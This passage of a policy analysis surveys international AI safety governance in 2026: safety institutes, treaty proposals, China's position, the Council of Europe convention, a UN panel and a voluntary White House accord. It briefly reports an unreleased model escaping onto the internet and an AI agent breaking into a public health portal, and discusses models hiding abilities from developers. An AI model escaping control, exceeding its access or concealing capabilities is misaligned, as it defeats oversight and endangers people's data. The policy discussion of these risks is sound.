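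The campaigners' disagreement with Brookings depends on when the danger arises. If people can contain a dangerous model after training with tests and safeguards, then institutes that share good tests are doing the most important work. If a sufficiently capable model could escape its developers or hide its abilities from them, testing after training would be too late and only a limit on training would help. OpenAI's September incident, in which an unreleased model got onto the internet, supports the campaigners' worry, but the company's pause afterwards shows that a developer can still regain control, at least with current models.

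*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes text for a ban. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and know little international law. They offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to divide its contents among several treaties.

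The word "superintelligence" has itself become ambiguous. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the order gave the new term the existing legal definition of AI and asked for a new definition within 60 days. If a treaty prohibited superintelligence without defining it, the American government's usage could extend the ban to ordinary AI such as spam filters.

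Many proposed treaties have narrower aims. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts about a dozen proposals and compares most of them to the Antarctic Treaty, which kept nuclear tests off one continent. Such treaties can be worthwhile, but they do not address the main danger.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and proposes a treaty that would use a network of safety institutes. Governments would set a threshold of computing power, and developers above it would face audits of their models, information security and management. According to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal, the international network would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military models and would have to include China and the United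 States.

This would turn the institutes into regulators. Developers now give testers access partly because the testers cannot stop a release, and developers would be more guarded with an institute that could halt a project worth billions. The institutes would therefore need a legal right of access instead of relying on voluntary cooperation. Governments would also have to decide whether a foreign institute could pause an American company or only the American institute could. Under the second option, each government would be judging its own industry.

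Diplomats could also start with a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, explain that governments first agree on loose obligations, then fill in the details through separate agreements called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a convention for AI that would cover shared benefits, shared risks and how to make legitimate decisions. Protocols would follow on the most urgent issues, including public safety and security.

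The speed of this method has varied widely. Governments agreed on a framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol with real limits in 1987. The climate convention dates from 1992, and its first protocol took effect in 2005. The tobacco convention of 2003 had no protocol until 2012. The ozone negotiations moved fastest partly because a few companies made the harmful chemicals and could develop substitutes. AI also has few leading producers, but they have no safer substitute to sell.

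Any of these treaties would face an American president who, at the UN in September, rejected an international scheme for governing AI. A treaty would also take time. Formal talks on autonomous weapons began under a UN arms convention in 2014. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a New York forum were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin, according to the Future of Life Institute.

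### China on the outside

China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but has never been a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues expected the United States and its allies to resist admitting the Chinese government, although they considered China highly relevant and apparently willing to cooperate. They suggested inviting particular Chinese researchers, university centres and technical organisations as associates or observers. CSIS proposed requiring new members to show that they had enough expertise to contribute. China would pass that test more easily than some current members, so the barrier to its membership is political.

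Members have reason to guard test techniques and company secrets, but China could work on incident definitions or data centre inspections without receiving either. Even that is awkward because the American centre has a stated aim of countering authoritarian influence, and the United States might leave a Network that admitted China.

China now has an institution that could take part. In February 2025 several leading universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations rather than a testing agency with government powers, so it would fit the observer tier fairly easily.

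China has also pursued AI cooperation outside the Network. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, argues that the organization should be a treaty-based body that harmonises safety standards, monitors compliance and helps countries obtain the technology. A year later, at an AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). The Network has ten members, and only Kenya is from Africa.

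Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two powers moving apart during these months. Chinese commentators also expected little from direct talks. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and accused Washington of wanting global rules that would lock other countries into a weaker position. The incident channel that followed in September had no published threshold or procedure, so the prediction of toothless clauses has held up so far.

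If the split becomes entrenched, developing countries may choose their safety tests according to who supplies their models. Two incompatible sets of tests would also make a treaty harder to write, because each side would want its own measurements in the text. *Safer together* recommended that the Network contact the AI centre that China runs with the BRICS countries. Chinese and American delegations could also work to keep the tests compatible in the international standards committee, where they already sit together.

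### What governments have already built

The one binding treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Kerry and colleagues report 82 signatories, but ten signed on the first day, including Britain, the EU and the United States. Canada and Japan signed the following February, so half the Network's members have signed it.

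The convention commits its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its clearest obligations cover public authorities' use of AI. For private companies, each party can apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Governments report to one another on their compliance, and the convention provides no inspectors.

The convention's exemptions cover most of what worries the institutes. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet made available for use. An unreleased model that was unusually good at hacking would qualify for the research exemption and probably the security one, so the convention would have given Britain little help in September.

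The research exemption does not apply, however, when testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. When an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, it may have put patients' privacy at risk. A party could reasonably argue that the convention covers tests capable of such an intrusion.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence but do not recommend particular policies, and governments exchange views in the Dialogue, which ends with a summary by the chairs. Neither deals with military AI. Their advantage is that every country, including China, can take part. On 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", as Aguirre recounts. Two days later Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue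 of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Guterres is about to leave office, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for the UN's role.

Some leaders want to go further. They want mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raise the possibility of an international oversight body. Finland and Norway launched their appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the day of the panel's warning. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the European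 Commission.

A meeting in Paris on 9 November produced the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and leading companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Network's founders had left such warnings out of their 2024 mission statement. The Paris pledge adds companies and heads of government as participants, but it is still not legally binding.

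Britain will have the next opportunity when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Andy Burnham told the UN that he would use the presidency to pursue common international safety standards, as Butcher reports. Such standards would be less than the global convention on which British MPs have asked for evidence. The G20 includes China, India and eight of the Network's ten members, all but Kenya and Singapore. It cannot make law, but its leaders can tell their agencies to carry out an agreement, as they did with the Basel capital rules. Any agreement will need American consent, and Trump prefers to let the companies police themselves.

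### The "morally binding" accord

Trump showed what he meant on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
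2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

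The accord is more precise than the Network's mission statement. Anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor or OpenAI has set up the committee, but nobody can show that an institute failed to share results "as appropriate". The accord also covers models during training, which the Network cannot do. But the auditors' findings go no further than the company's board. Görgen stresses that no public authority receives them, so a government, including the American one, would learn of a bad audit only if the company chose to disclose it.

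The Medicare case suggests how companies use that discretion. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, according to Görgen. The accord would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

Even the signatories disagreed about what they had signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the steps into law. Ten days after the signing, the administration announced that developers must report security incidents, so the voluntary promise did not prevent a firmer rule, at least within the United States.

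Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning another private body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that it would decide how companies should report incidents. If it starts before governments have agreed on their own definition, the companies' version could easily become the default.

| Arrangement | Legally binding | Includes China | Covers unreleased models | Who checks |
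|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify | No | Mostly exempt | Governments report to one another |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | Yes | No | Nobody |
| G20 plan for 2027 | Not as a G20 decision | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | No | No | Yes, at six companies | Auditors who report to company boards |
| The Network | No | No | Only if the developer and its government agree | Nobody |

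### How the Network changes the odds of a treaty

A network can make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it can also make one seem less necessary. Suppose a government values a treaty at 10 and puts the political and technical work of getting it at 8 on the same scale. It negotiates because it gains 2. If a network already provides 1 of the benefits and saves 3 of the work, the treaty would add 9 in benefits for 5 in work, and the gain rises to 4. If the network instead provides 4 of the benefits and saves only 1 of the work, the treaty would add 6 in benefits for 7 in work, so the government does not negotiate.

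These numbers are invented, but they distinguish the Network's activities quite well. Common testing formats provide most of what a treaty on testing formats would, so nobody is likely to negotiate one. Trial inspections of data centres would not restrain developers by themselves, but they would do much of the technical work that now stands in the way of an agreement. By this reasoning, the Network would make a binding limit more likely if it practised verification, but would have little effect on the chances of one if it only refined its benchmarks.

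Partial success can also reduce public pressure. The 1963 treaty that confined American, British and Soviet nuclear tests to underground sites sharply reduced the fallout that had frightened people, although France and China kept testing in the air. Governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban. A well-publicised network could similarly reduce pressure if ministers pointed to it whenever voters demanded limits on AI. For now, the White House accord is more likely to reassure voters, because few of them have heard of the Network.

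The list of leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call is slight evidence on this point. Those named at its launch included the leaders of Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia and the Netherlands, none of which has its own seat in the Network. Perhaps members feel less urgency because they already have a forum for the problem. A simpler explanation is that several members depend heavily on American models and do not want to annoy the US government.

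The choice of tasks for the institutes matters more than either effect, and Britain will have unusual influence over that choice in 2027. If Britain is still coordinating the Network while it chairs the G20, it could ask the institutes to write the technical part of an agreement, such as a definition of a serious incident or a procedure for checking a data centre, and invite Chinese specialists through the G20. A disarmament conference gave a similar mandate to the seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban.
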